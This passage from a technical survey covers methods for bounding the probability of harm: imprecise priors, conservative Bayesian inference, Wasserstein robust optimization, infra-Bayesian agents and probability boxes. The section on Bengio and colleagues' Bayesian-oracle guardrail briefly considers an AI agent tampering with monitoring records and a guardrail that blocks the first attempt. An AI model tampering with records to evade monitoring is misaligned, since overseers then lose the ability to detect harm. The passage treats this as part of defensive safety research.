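|---|---|---|
| π₀ alone | 4.8×10⁻⁷ | 4.8×10⁻⁷ |
| Density ratio, factor 2 | 9.6×10⁻⁷ | 9.6×10⁻⁷ |
| ε-contamination, ε = 0.1 | 5.8×10⁻⁶ | 0.044 |
| Total variation, ε = 0.1 | 5.9×10⁻⁶ | 0.044 |

The density ratio class gives the lowest figures because it only reweights the rates that π₀ already includes. Posterior odds are prior odds times a ratio of likelihoods, so if the prior odds are at most doubled, the posterior odds are at most doubled too, however much data comes in. But every prior in the class gives zero weight to any rate that π₀ leaves out, so the class protects the engineers only against weighting the included rates badly.

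Contamination and total variation classes both include priors that give weight to rates π₀ left out, and their results in the table are nearly the same. But a contaminated prior keeps at least 90 per cent of the weight that π₀ gave to each rate, while a total variation class includes priors that give no weight to a possibility if π₀ gave it 0.1 or less. If π₀ had given the low rate 0.1 and the high rate 0.9, some prior in the total variation class would have given the low rate zero. The upper probability of the high rate would then have stayed at 1, however many clean runs were observed.

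### Starting near ignorance

Walley (1996) begins with someone who has no good reason to prefer any particular prior. A closed bag holds coloured marbles, and nobody knows which colours or how many. Walley proposes that the probability that the next marble is red should start as the whole range from 0 to 1 and narrow as marbles are drawn.

With two outcomes, harm and no harm, his model uses *beta* distributions, a family of priors over θ. Each has a mean t and a strength s, which measures how many observations the prior is worth. Its density is proportional to θ^{st−1}(1−θ)^{s(1−t)−1}. Multiplying this by the likelihood adds k to the first exponent and n − k to the second, which gives another beta distribution. The mean of that distribution is the probability of harm on the next run:

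$$P(\text{harm next}\mid k,n)=\frac{k+st}{n+s}.$$

Walley fixes s and lets t take every value between 0 and 1. The resulting upper and lower probabilities are

$$\overline{P}=\frac{k+s}{n+s},\qquad \underline{P}=\frac{k}{n+s}.$$

We get the upper probability by adding s imaginary runs to the record and counting all of them as harms. Before any data, the range from lower to upper probability is 0 to 1. After n runs its width is s/(n+s), so the first s runs halve it.

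After 10,000 runs without harm, and with s = 2, the upper probability of harm on the next run is 2/10,002, or about 0.0002. Reaching the plant's tolerable level of 0.001 takes 1,998 runs without harm. Reaching one in a million takes about two million, or about three million if one of the runs causes harm.

When there are more than two outcomes, *Dirichlet* distributions replace beta distributions, and the same formulas hold for each outcome. Walley calls this the *imprecise Dirichlet model*. Its main advantage is that, unlike with a uniform prior, the answer does not depend on how anyone sorts the outcomes. If the plant's log has one category for harm and one for no harm, a uniform prior and 1,000 clean runs give a probability of harm of 1/1,002. If the log divides harm into ten kinds, the uniform prior gives the ten together 10/1,011, about ten times as much, on the same evidence. Walley's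 upper probability with s = 2 is 2/1,002 in both cases. Coolen and Augustin's *Learning from multinomial data* presents an alternative that makes no assumption about the number of categories.

The range of probabilities can be narrow for the next run but wide for other questions about θ. Bernard's lectures *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2006) consider 100 trials in which an event never happened, with s set to 1. The upper probability of the event on the next trial is 1/101, but the probability that the underlying rate exceeds 0.001 ranges from 0 to 0.905. At a rate of exactly 0.001, 100 trials without the event have a probability of about 0.9, so they are weak evidence about which side of 0.001 the rate lies on.

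### How strong should the prior be?

This model's results depend heavily on s. With no harms on record, doubling s roughly doubles the upper probability. *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009) reports Walley's advice to choose a value between 1 and 2 for s.

The best argument for setting s to at least 1 comes from classical statistics, as Bernard explains. Suppose ten trials give eight successes and two failures, and we test the hypothesis that the chance of success is at most one half. A classical test gives a p-value, the probability of results as extreme as these if the chance were exactly one half. The p-value ranges from 0.011 to 0.055, depending on whether the experimenter planned to stop after ten trials, eight successes or two failures, and on whether the observed result itself counts as extreme. Walley's model with s = 1 gives the hypothesis a posterior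 probability with exactly the same range, so its conclusions hold whichever plan the experimenter had.

The argument for s = 2 is that the set should include the priors that other statisticians regard as neutral. With two outcomes, the uniform prior has a strength of 2, so s = 2 is the smallest value that covers it. Bernard also supports s = 2 for estimating an average over many categories. But with K categories, a uniform prior has a strength of K, and covering it would make the bounds very weak when K is large. Bernard calls the problem unsettled, and his open questions include a principle that would cap s. Neither argument is based on the consequences of being wrong about a harm.

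*A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) objects to s = 2 for a different reason. It deals with failures that strike several components at once, for which the records often show zero. Analysts in this field usually know something in advance, so they also limit t, the prior mean. If they are sure that t is at most 0.01, a hundred clean runs with s = 2 cut the upper probability from 0.01 to 0.02/102, or about 0.0002. That is a fiftyfold drop on weak evidence, since a system with a failure rate of 0.01 has a 37 per cent chance of passing a hundred runs cleanly. The paper concludes that the upper probability falls too fast after zero counts, and proposes a range of values for s. If s can range from 2 to 100, the upper probability after the hundred clean runs is 1/200, or 0.005, which is much easier to defend.

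### How the two models are related

Walley's model looks very different from a contaminated prior, but its predictions have the same form. Bernard writes the posterior mean as a weighted average of the observed frequency f = k/n and the prior mean t:

$$\frac{k+st}{n+s}=(1-\varepsilon)\,f+\varepsilon\,t,\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{s}{n+s}.$$

Since t is free, the set of predictions is an ε-contamination of the observed frequencies. After 10,000 runs with s = 2, ε is about 0.0002. Any outcome that has not yet occurred has upper probability ε, so the bound cannot be lower than ε.

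In the robust Bayesian model, ε stays fixed, and clean runs lower the upper probability of harm by reducing the posterior weight of any contaminating prior q that favours high rates of harm. Before any runs, the engineers' π₀ with ε = 0.1 gives an upper probability of about 0.1, because q may assign harm a probability of 1. After 1,000 clean runs, the upper probability falls to about 0.00014, while Walley's model with s = 2 gives 0.002 on the same record. The engineers' bound is fourteen times lower because they give nine-tenths of the prior weight to π₀, which strongly favours a rate of 0.0001. If they have no good grounds for that weighting, they should use the higher figure.

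### The worst prior that fits a few beliefs

Many assessors are between these positions, because they cannot defend a whole prior but can defend one or two statements about it, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that the failure rate meets the design goal". *Conservative Bayesian inference* takes such statements as constraints and finds the prior satisfying them that gives the least favourable posterior. Bishop, Strigini and colleagues developed it for software such as nuclear plant protection systems.

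Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to autonomous vehicles. Let θ now be the probability of a fatality per mile, g the design goal, and c the assessor's prior confidence that θ is at most g. The assessor wants to claim that θ is at most some larger number b. After n miles without a fatality, the worst prior has just two points. It puts the favourable weight c at g, the acceptable rate that fits a clean record worst, and the remaining 1 − c just above b, the unacceptable rate that fits it best. The posterior confidence in the claim is then

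$$\frac{c\,(1-g)^n}{c\,(1-g)^n+(1-c)(1-b)^n}.$$

Setting this to 0.95 and solving for n gives, for small rates,

$$n\approx\frac{1}{b-g}\,\ln\frac{19\,(1-c)}{c}.$$

American drivers had 1.09×10⁻⁸ fatalities per mile in 2013. Suppose a company's design goal is to make its cars a hundred times safer than that, and it wants to show with 95 per cent confidence that they are at least as safe as those drivers. In a RAND Corporation study, classical statistics gave a requirement of 275 million miles without a fatality. Zhao and colleagues' conservative method requires 69 million if the prior confidence that the design goal is met is 0.9, and 476 million if it is 0.1. The conservative method can therefore require less testing than the classical one, but only if the assessor already has strong evidence that the design goal is met.

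No amount of driving can support a claim stricter than the design goal, because the stated belief allows all of the favourable probability to sit exactly at the goal and so gives no support to any lower rate.

Claiming a rate of at most 4.12×10⁻⁹ after one fatality requires 1.15 billion miles with a uniform prior and 3.88 billion with the conservative method at c = 0.9. The worst prior now puts the favourable weight on the *lowest* rate the assessor considers possible, because a nearly perfect car would almost never have produced the fatality. Zhao and colleagues set that rate at 10⁻¹⁵, on the grounds that tyres and engines sometimes fail. Few people would dispute this number, but by the same formula a limit of 10⁻¹² would reduce the requirement to about 2.2 billion miles. With no lower limit, no amount of further driving could restore confidence in the claim.

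The method also applies when the cars move to a new city. Suppose the cars have driven their 69 million clean miles in city A, and the assessor is 99 per cent confident that city B is no more dangerous. The company then needs another 19 million clean miles in B. If the assessor is only 80 per cent confident, the company needs 170 million, more than A required from scratch, because the assessor had 90 per cent confidence in the design goal for A but has only the comparison with A to rely on for B.

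### Conservative for one claim only

Zhao and colleagues warn that the worst-case prior depends on the question. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in a bound on θ differs from the one that gives the highest expected θ, so using the first to estimate expected θ gives an answer that is too optimistic. Verifiers usually want the probability of harm in future runs, so they have to find the worst-case prior for that probability separately.

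Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give a general solution for the probability that software will handle its next m demands without failing. They compare it with a uniform prior, under which 4,602 failure-free demands are enough to give a 99 per cent probability that the next 46 will succeed. They then keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to failure rates below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴. Under the worst prior that shares those three probabilities, the same assurance takes 46,861 failure-free demands. The tenfold difference comes entirely from how the probability is spread within the three ranges, and people seldom have reasons for choosing a particular spread.

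A different kind of prior belief can lower the upper probability much further. Strigini and Povyakalo considered an assessor who gives some probability to the software having no faults at all. If that probability is 0.9 and the assessor states no other beliefs, 1,000 clean runs lower the upper probability of failure on the next run to about 0.00004, compared with 0.002 in Walley's model with s = 2. But one failure proves that the software has a fault, and the upper probability then jumps to 1 and stays there. Salako and Muhammad defend results of this kind. The assessor has stated no belief about how bad faulty software might be, so the worst case can't be ruled out.

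The same two researchers have since found a way for the method to mislead. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides when a self-driving car should intervene. It can raise a false alarm or miss a danger, but many logs record only that it failed. In their example, the monitor makes one error after about 9×10¹¹ correct decisions, and the assessor wants to know how many more correct decisions would restore 95 per cent confidence:

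| What the assessor uses | Further correct decisions needed |
|---|---|
| The error, but not its type | About 10¹⁰ |
| The type, and a lower limit on the rate of each type | About 10¹³ |
| The type, and a lower limit on the total error rate only | No number is enough |

In the last case, the worst prior can put all of its favourable weight on a monitor that never makes that type of error, and the single error rules that monitor out. An assessor who ignores the type misses this possibility and reports a figure that is conservative only for data without error types. When the log does not record types, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and using the lowest.

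They also test the assumption, used in every calculation so far in this section, that errors are independent. In a model where an error can depend on what happened just before, and the assessor has some doubt about independence, more clean data raises the worst-case confidence at first but eventually lowers it towards zero. A safe monitor would produce a very long clean record, but so would an unsafe one that has spent a long time in easy conditions.

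## Sets built from data to contain the true model

A set of priors records opinions about the harm rate, and nobody can check whether the right opinion is among them. Another approach uses data to build a set of distributions that contains the true one with a stated probability, such as 95 per cent. If the set contains the true distribution, the true probability of harm is at most the highest probability of harm under any distribution in the set. The 95 per cent describes the procedure, meaning that if engineers collected fresh data many times and built a new set each time, at least 95 per cent of those sets would contain the true distribution.

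### Three kinds of ambiguity set

Distributionally robust optimization, a branch of operations research, selects the decision with the best worst-case performance over a set of probability distributions, called the ambiguity set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the field to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 asked how many papers a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

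Sets that fix a mean and a variance are still common. Suppose chlorine becomes unsafe at 4 milligrams per litre, and the concentration leaving the plant has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The unsafe level is ten standard deviations above the mean. Over all distributions with that mean and standard deviation, the highest probability of reaching it is 1/(1+10²), or about 0.0099. Under a normal distribution, the probability would be less than 10⁻²³. The bound stays at 0.0099 even if the engineers have enough data to know the mean and variance exactly, because very different distributions can share both.

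More data can help if the set is a neighbourhood of the *empirical distribution*, which gives each of N samples a probability of 1/N. One way to measure closeness is a *divergence*, which averages a penalty on the ratio between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcome. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2018), in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, point out that in the usual version, members of the set can give positive probability only to outcomes already in the data. If none of the plant's samples was unsafe, the upper probability of harm is therefore zero, whatever the radius. Kuhn and colleagues also describe a wider version that admits unseen outcomes, but it treats an outcome just beyond the data the same as one far away.

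The *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions accounts for how far apart outcomes are. If each distribution is pictured as a pile of sand, the distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand times the distance it travels. A *Wasserstein ball* of radius r around the empirical distribution contains every distribution within distance r of it.

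To find the member of the ball that makes harm most probable, one carries samples into the unsafe region, nearest first, until the budget r runs out. The same answer comes from a dual formula, which Kuhn and colleagues prove for losses in general. If the loss is 1 in the unsafe region and 0 elsewhere, and dᵢ is the distance from sample i to that region, the formula becomes

$$\overline{P}(H)=\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda r+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(0,\;1-\lambda d_i)\Big\}.$$

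Here λ is a penalty per unit of distance. Moving sample i into the unsafe region gains 1 and incurs a penalty of λdᵢ, so the move is worthwhile only if λdᵢ is below 1.

If every sample reads exactly 2 milligrams per litre, each is at a distance of 2 from the unsafe region. Moving a share q of the probability into that region uses 2q of the radius, so a radius of 0.1 allows a share of 0.05 to move, and the upper probability of harm is 0.05. The dual formula gives the same value at λ = 1/2, where the second term is zero and the first is 0.1/2. As with the weights on tickets, a poor choice of λ still gives a valid bound, such as 0.06 for λ = 0.6. If one sample in a hundred had instead been at a distance of 0.5, moving its probability would use less of the radius, and the upper probability would rise to 0.0575.

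### Choosing the radius

If every sample is at a distance of 2, the bound is r/2, so meeting the plant's tolerable level of 0.001 requires a radius of at most 0.002. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) uses a *concentration theorem* to set the radius. The theorem limits the probability that the empirical distribution is further than r from the true one. With this radius, the computed bound is at least the true probability of harm with confidence 1−β, where the engineers choose β.

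This takes a lot of data. With one measured quantity, the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so going from 0.1 to 0.002 requires 2,500 times as many samples. With m ≥ 3 quantities, it shrinks only in proportion to N^(−1/m), so the same reduction for ten quantities requires about 10¹⁷ times as many samples. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) notes that these radii can also depend on unknown features of the true distribution.

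Many people therefore choose the ball's radius by cross-validation. They hold back part of the data, try several radii on the rest, and keep the one whose decisions do best on the held-back part. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) lists this among several alternatives that adapt better to the data than concentration theorems do. But a radius that leads to good decisions may be too small for the ball to contain the true distribution, and according to the 2026 paper on conformal prediction, the coverage guarantee no longer follows. For rare harms, cross-validation can fail completely. If no run in the record caused harm, the held-back runs contain no harm either, and a radius of zero fits them perfectly.

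*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (2026) compares three radii in simulations with between 10 and 10,000 samples: the one that cross-validation selects, the one with the lowest loss on new data, and the smallest one whose bound held in at least 95 per cent of trials. A verifier wants the third. The researchers could find it because they could run as many trials as they liked with samples from a distribution they had chosen, which the engineers at a plant can't do.

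Engineers who need to bound only one expected value can compromise by using a smaller set. Kuhn and colleagues review results showing that a divergence set can give correct confidence limits for one expected value even when it is far too small to be a confidence region for the whole distribution. The uncertainty then shrinks roughly as 1/√N, regardless of how many quantities the engineers measure. However, the stated confidence is exact only in the limit of large samples, which is little help when the record contains no harms. The set is also safe only for the quantity used to choose its size, much like the worst-case priors in conservative Bayesian inference.

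### The same arithmetic without any doubt about the model

Not every upper expectation reflects uncertainty about the true distribution. *Conditional value-at-risk*, a standard measure in finance, is roughly the average loss in the worst share β of cases. For a loss X with distribution P, it equals

$$\text{CVaR}_\beta(X)=\min_{s}\Big\{s+\tfrac1\beta E_P[\max(X-s,0)]\Big\}=\max_{Q\,\le\,P/\beta}E_Q[X],$$

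where the maximum is over all distributions Q that give no event more than 1/β times its probability under P. It is therefore an upper expectation over a credal set. Kuhn and colleagues describe a more general theorem that represents every coherent risk measure, under a mild continuity condition, as a worst-case expectation.

Suppose the engineers are certain that the sensor reads correctly, so that the probability of harm is 0.0002, and they report conditional value-at-risk for the worst 5 per cent of cases. If the loss is 1 for harm and 0 otherwise, the result is 0.0002/0.05 = 0.004. A second team, which didn't know the state of the sensor, reported the same figure. The first team's figure reflects strong aversion to a risk it knows precisely, while the second team's reflects ignorance of the risk. More data could lower only the second team's figure, so a verifier should publish how it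 built the set along with the number.

### A set of plausible theories

Confidence statements for Wasserstein balls usually assume that the samples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. An AI agent breaks that assumption, because its actions affect what it observes next and it changes its behaviour as it learns. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) derive a bound that does not require this assumption. They want a guardrail that checks each action an agent proposes and blocks those that may be too likely to cause harm.

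The construction starts with a finite or countable list of *theories*. Each theory gives probabilities for every sequence of observations and for harm in any context, such as a proposed action. Theory i has prior weight P(i), and Bayes' rule turns the prior weights into posterior weights as observations arrive. One theory, i*, is true, but nobody knows which.

The main danger is that misleading data might drive the posterior of the true theory close to zero. To show that this is unlikely, let Wₜ be 1 divided by that posterior after t observations. Write p*(z) for the probability that the true theory gives to the next observation z, and m(z) for the average of all the theories' probabilities, weighted by their posteriors. Bayes' rule multiplies the true theory's posterior by p*(z)/m(z), so it multiplies W by m(z)/p*(z). Since z really does occur with probability p*(z), the expected value of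 the next W is

$$E[W_{t+1}]=\sum_{z:\,p^*(z)>0}p^*(z)\,W_t\,\frac{m(z)}{p^*(z)}\;\le\;W_t\sum_z m(z)=W_t.$$

A *supermartingale* is a process that never rises in expectation. The paper compares it to a share price on which nobody can expect to make money. *Ville's inequality* says that a non-negative supermartingale starting at W₀ has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching W₀/δ. If the probability were higher, one could expect a profit from buying the share and selling it when it reached that price. Here the process is the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior, so W₀ is 1/P(i*). With probability at least 1−δ, the posterior therefore never falls below δP(i*), however long the agent runs.

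The set only has to keep every theory with at least that much posterior weight. Bengio and colleagues rank the theories from most to least probable and keep each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the running total, meaning its own posterior plus those of all the theories above it. The total never exceeds 1, so every theory with a posterior of at least α stays in the set. If α is less than δP(i*), then with probability at least 1−δ,

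$$P(H\mid i^*,x)\;\le\;\max_{i\in I^\alpha_t}P(H\mid i,x)\qquad\text{for every time } t \text{ and every context } x,$$

where Iᵗ is shorthand for the set that α selects at time t, written Iᵅₜ in the formula. The right-hand side is the upper probability of harm over the selected theories.

To see what α does, suppose the engineers gave four theories about the sensor equal priors, and some test runs have led to these posteriors:

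| Theory | Posterior | Share of running total | Probability of harm on the next run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads true | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.0002 |
| Reads high | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.0035 |
| Reads low | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.0040 |
| Has a loose connection | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.5 |

With α = 0.05, the set leaves out the loose connection and the bound is 0.004. But each prior is 0.25, so the theorem supports that bound with just under 80 per cent confidence. For 95 per cent confidence, α must be below 0.0125, which keeps the loose connection in the set and raises the bound to 0.5. The posterior average is 0.0115, which is higher than the bound with α = 0.05. Averaging can therefore be more cautious than taking a maximum over a set, because an average still counts a small probability of a disaster that the set may leave out.

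Longer lists of theories require a smaller α. With a thousand equally weighted theories and 95 per cent confidence, α must be below 0.00005. If the true theory takes 100 bits to describe and its prior is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, α must be below about 4×10⁻³². Even at that level, data can eliminate theories that predict the observations badly, but not a theory that has agreed with the true one so far and differs only about what the next action will do.

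Keeping a set of theories also helps when the data cannot identify the right one. Suppose H means that harm has occurred in one theory, and that the monitoring system has recorded harm in another. As long as the monitoring works, both theories predict the same data, so no method that picks a single best theory can use the data to tell which is right. Bengio and colleagues show that, with a small enough α, both theories are very likely to stay in the set until the monitoring first fails. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper with them.

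### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues test the bound on a *bandit*, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, or arms, with unknown rewards. Each of the ten arms has ten features that are either present or absent. A hidden list specifies which features add 1 to an arm's average reward, and each reward also includes random noise. The agent starts with equal weights on all 1,024 possible lists and favours arms with high expected rewards. An episode lasts up to 25 steps, but the bandit explodes and ends it if a reward exceeds a limit, so the arms with the highest average rewards are the most dangerous.

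A guardrail rejects any arm whose estimated probability of an explosion exceeds a threshold C, and the episode also ends if it rejects every arm. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each of four guardrails, which differ in the estimate they use:

| Estimate of harm | Result |
|---|---|
| Probability under the true theory, as an ideal for comparison | Almost no explosions when C is low, but many at C = 0.1 |
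| Posterior average | No explosions when C is low; many at higher C, generally with less reward than the ideal |
| Highest probability among theories selected by α | Depends strongly on α |
| Probability under the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability | Very cautious, much like a low α |

The last estimate comes from a separate theorem for independent observations. As these accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the true theory, and after some number of observations the estimate is always at least the true probability of harm. The theorem does not give that number, and the bandit's observations are not independent.

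When α was close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected an arm, and explosions were frequent. The extra risk increased reward up to a point, but at C = 0.1 the reward lost to early explosions eventually exceeded the gains from the high-reward arms. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every arm, so there were few explosions and little reward. Values in between performed much like the posterior average, and sometimes led to both more explosions and less reward. In this experiment, the set had no clear advantage over the posterior average except at settings where the guardrail rejected almost every arm.

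The theorem offers no guarantee in this experiment unless α is below 1/1,024. At larger values of α, the estimates still exceeded the true probability of harm much more often than the theorem requires, but this good overall record came from the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. Tests of such a guardrail should therefore check its estimates on dangerous actions separately.

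### If the true theory is not on the list

The proof assumes *realizability*, meaning that the true theory is on the list and has a positive prior. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a commentary on the result, argues that this assumption undermines the guarantee. Confirming the assumption would require showing that the list contains a correct model of everything relevant to harm, and an AI developer who could show that would already have solved much of the original safety problem.

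Bayesian updating can give misleading results when the true theory is not among those considered. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and an observer who considers only two theories, one in which the coin favours heads and another in which it favours tails to the same degree. The observer's posterior never settles, and repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to certainty in each false theory. In other cases the posterior settles on the theories whose predictions are closest to the truth, but these theories can predict ordinary observations very well and still be wrong about a rare accident.

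The assumption that the list contains the true theory is partly testable, because if every theory on the list predicts badly, the list is probably missing something. But good predictions don't show that the list is complete, so the objection still applies to an AI system that acts in the open world. It is weaker for a dosing controller, whose pumps and sensors can fail in a limited number of ways.

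One response, which Burgess and Cohen take in *Partial Bayesian Models for Guaranteed Safe AI*, is to use partial models. These make predictions only when they are active, so a weather model need not predict politics. Burgess has proved that if the list includes an accurate partial model, the combined predictions become accurate at the times when that model is active. Burgess and Cohen are working on a corresponding bound on harm.

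### Hypotheses that are themselves credal sets

*Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, builds the same idea into every hypothesis. Where an ordinary hypothesis gives one distribution over what will follow each action, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis gives a credal set, and it is true if the real distribution always lies in that set. At the water plant, a hypothesis could specify how the pump responds to commands and leave open how dirty the incoming river water will be, so the engineers would not need a model of the farms upstream.

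This approach still assumes some realizability, because at least one hypothesis on the list has to be true. A hypothesis that allows every distribution is always true but gives only vacuous bounds, so the list needs a true hypothesis that rules out some distributions. This requires much less than a complete model of the world. For example, the engineers can test a claim about the pump without knowing anything about the river.

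Kosoy studies how an agent can learn which hypothesis is true in a game called a *robust bandit*. An adversary secretly picks a true hypothesis h*. In each round the learner chooses an arm x, the adversary chooses any distribution in the credal set h*(x), and the learner sees an outcome y drawn from it and receives a reward r(x, y). The best reward per round that anyone who knew h* could guarantee is

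$$V^*=\max_x\;\min_{P\in h^*(x)}E_P[r(x,y)].$$

The learner's *regret* over T rounds is TV* minus its expected total reward. This compares the learner's reward with what it could *guarantee* if it knew h*, so the learner doesn't have to predict the adversary's choices. If regret grows more slowly than T, the expected average reward per round is at least V* minus an error that goes to zero as T grows.

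Kosoy had shown earlier that regret can grow as slowly as √T for a large class of these games, but gave no efficient algorithm. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for a special case, in which arms and outcomes are points in two balls and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the arm to the average outcome. The learner keeps an ellipsoid that represents the combinations of arm and average outcome it has evidence for, and plays the arm with the best worst-case score. Because the ellipsoid starts out too small, the scores are too optimistic. If the average outcome strays too far from what the ellipsoid allows, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid and chooses again, which happens only about log T times.

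The first proof gave a regret bound of about T^(2/3), which OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra then improved to about √T. Apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can do better, because the game includes ordinary linear bandits, for which √T is known to be the limit.

Small changes make the problem NP-hard, which means that no algorithm is likely to solve every case efficiently. One such change is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list, such as the possible accidents in a safety case. Finding the best arm is then hard even for someone who already knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case in which finding the best arm is easy once the hypothesis is known, but learning the hypothesis is hard.

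Low regret is also a different kind of guarantee from an upper probability of harm. Over 10,000 rounds, a regret of √T still allows the equivalent of 100 rounds of maximum loss. That is acceptable if the losses are small and recoverable, but not if a single round could be a disaster. Bengio and colleagues avoid this problem by checking an action before the agent takes it.

### Infra-Bayesian agents in practice

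Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agents of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Each member of an agent's set consists of a weighted distribution and a constant offset. When an observation rules out some possible futures, the agent adds the reward it had expected in them to the offset, whereas Bayes' rule would discard it. The offset keeps the agent's later choices consistent with the plan it made at the start. If the set has only one member, the agent behaves exactly like a Bayesian one.

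Their main experiment has two arms, one paying 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a risky world the better arm also has a small chance of costing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probability to being in a risky world, and chooses the arm with the best worst-case value. The Bayesian agents in this table always choose the arm with the highest expected reward:

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
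|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior when most worlds were risky. When most were safe, its median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's, because it kept avoiding an arm that was almost always harmless.

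The Bayesian agent failed because its prior was extremely poor. The reported regrets imply that the trap is triggered about once in 100 pulls, so the better arm loses about 10 per pull on average in a risky world. Its advantage in a safe world is only 0.4. A Bayesian agent that knew which arm was better would therefore avoid that arm once it gave a risky world a probability above about 4 per cent. The experiment shows that a set protects against a badly wrong prior, but a moderately cautious prior would also have prevented this failure.

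In another test by Aryal and colleagues, an unknown mechanism resets each arm's chance of paying 1 at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The agent always chooses the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4, and would do so even if the first had paid more in every round so far. This is sensible against an opponent who might lower the first arm's chance once the agent switches to it, but wasteful if the payouts follow a stable pattern. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would choose the same arm. Their agents so far handle only small sets of hypotheses, and only decisions that do not change the situation the agent faces next.

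## Bounding failure rates when distributions and dependence are unknown

Many of the methods above need a long record of the whole system, which is often unavailable. Reactor core melts, for example, are too rare for engineers to estimate their frequency by counting them. Engineers instead estimate how often the switches, pumps and relays fail, and then combine the figures. To combine them, they need the shape of each quantity's distribution and how the failures depend on one another, but they seldom know either.

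Many analysts assume that distributions have a convenient shape and that variables are independent. In *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) argue that the default should be to assume nothing about dependence. Anyone who wants a narrower answer then has to justify it with evidence. Slides from the 2007 symposium of SIPTA, the society for imprecise probability, call a single probability distribution "lying", because it specifies more than the analyst knows, and a bare interval "cowardice", because it specifies less. Their alternative is *probability bounds analysis*, which uses whatever the analyst knows about probabilities and represents the remaining uncertainty as bounds.

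### Boxes around a distribution

The cumulative distribution F of a quantity X gives, for each level x, the probability that X is at most x. A *probability box*, or p-box, is a pair of such functions with the unknown F somewhere between them:

$$\underline{F}(x)\le F(x)\le \overline{F}(x)\quad\text{for every } x.$$

It is a credal set containing every distribution whose cumulative curve stays between the two bounds. Since the probability of exceeding x is 1 − F(x), the upper probability of exceeding it comes from the *lower* curve:

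$$\overline{P}(X>x)=1-\underline{F}(x).$$

*Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) credits Williamson and Downs with introducing these bounds in 1990, along with algorithms for adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing quantities with such bounds.

Take the chlorine concentration again, which becomes unsafe at 4 milligrams per litre. If the engineers know only that it lies between 1 and 5, it might always be 5, so the upper probability of an unsafe level is 1. Now suppose they also know that the mean is 2. To put as much probability p as possible at 4, they must put the rest as low as possible, at 1, so that the mean still comes out right:

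$$4p+1(1-p)=2,\qquad p=\tfrac13.$$

They can also assume a family of distributions and give an interval for each parameter. For a normal distribution with a mean between 1.8 and 2.2 and a standard deviation between 0.2 and 0.5, the worst case has the highest mean and the largest standard deviation.

| What the engineers assume | Upper probability of an unsafe level |
|---|---|
| Range from 1 to 5 | 1 |
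| The same range, median of 2 | 0.5 |
| The same range, mean of 2 | 0.33 |
| Mean of 2, standard deviation of 0.2 | 0.0099 |
| Normal, mean 1.8 to 2.2, standard deviation 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.00016 |

The last row allows a larger spread than the row above it, yet its bound is about sixty times lower. The whole reduction comes from assuming a normal distribution. Ferson and colleagues say that assuming a distribution's shape is the easiest way to get an input and probably the hardest to defend. They add that risk analysts often misuse the usual argument for normality, the central limit theorem, which requires many roughly independent contributions with none dominating.

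Measurements can also produce a box. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov method shifts the observed cumulative curve up and down by a fixed margin, about 1.36/√N for 95 per cent confidence. After 10,000 independent samples with none above 4, the upper probability of an unsafe level would still be 0.0136. A confidence limit for the unsafe threshold alone would be about 0.0003. The box is much looser because it has to hold at every level at once.

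### "And", "or" and unknown dependence

Let a and b be the probabilities of two events A and B. The event that both happen is part of each, so its probability cannot exceed the smaller of a and b. For the other limit, start from

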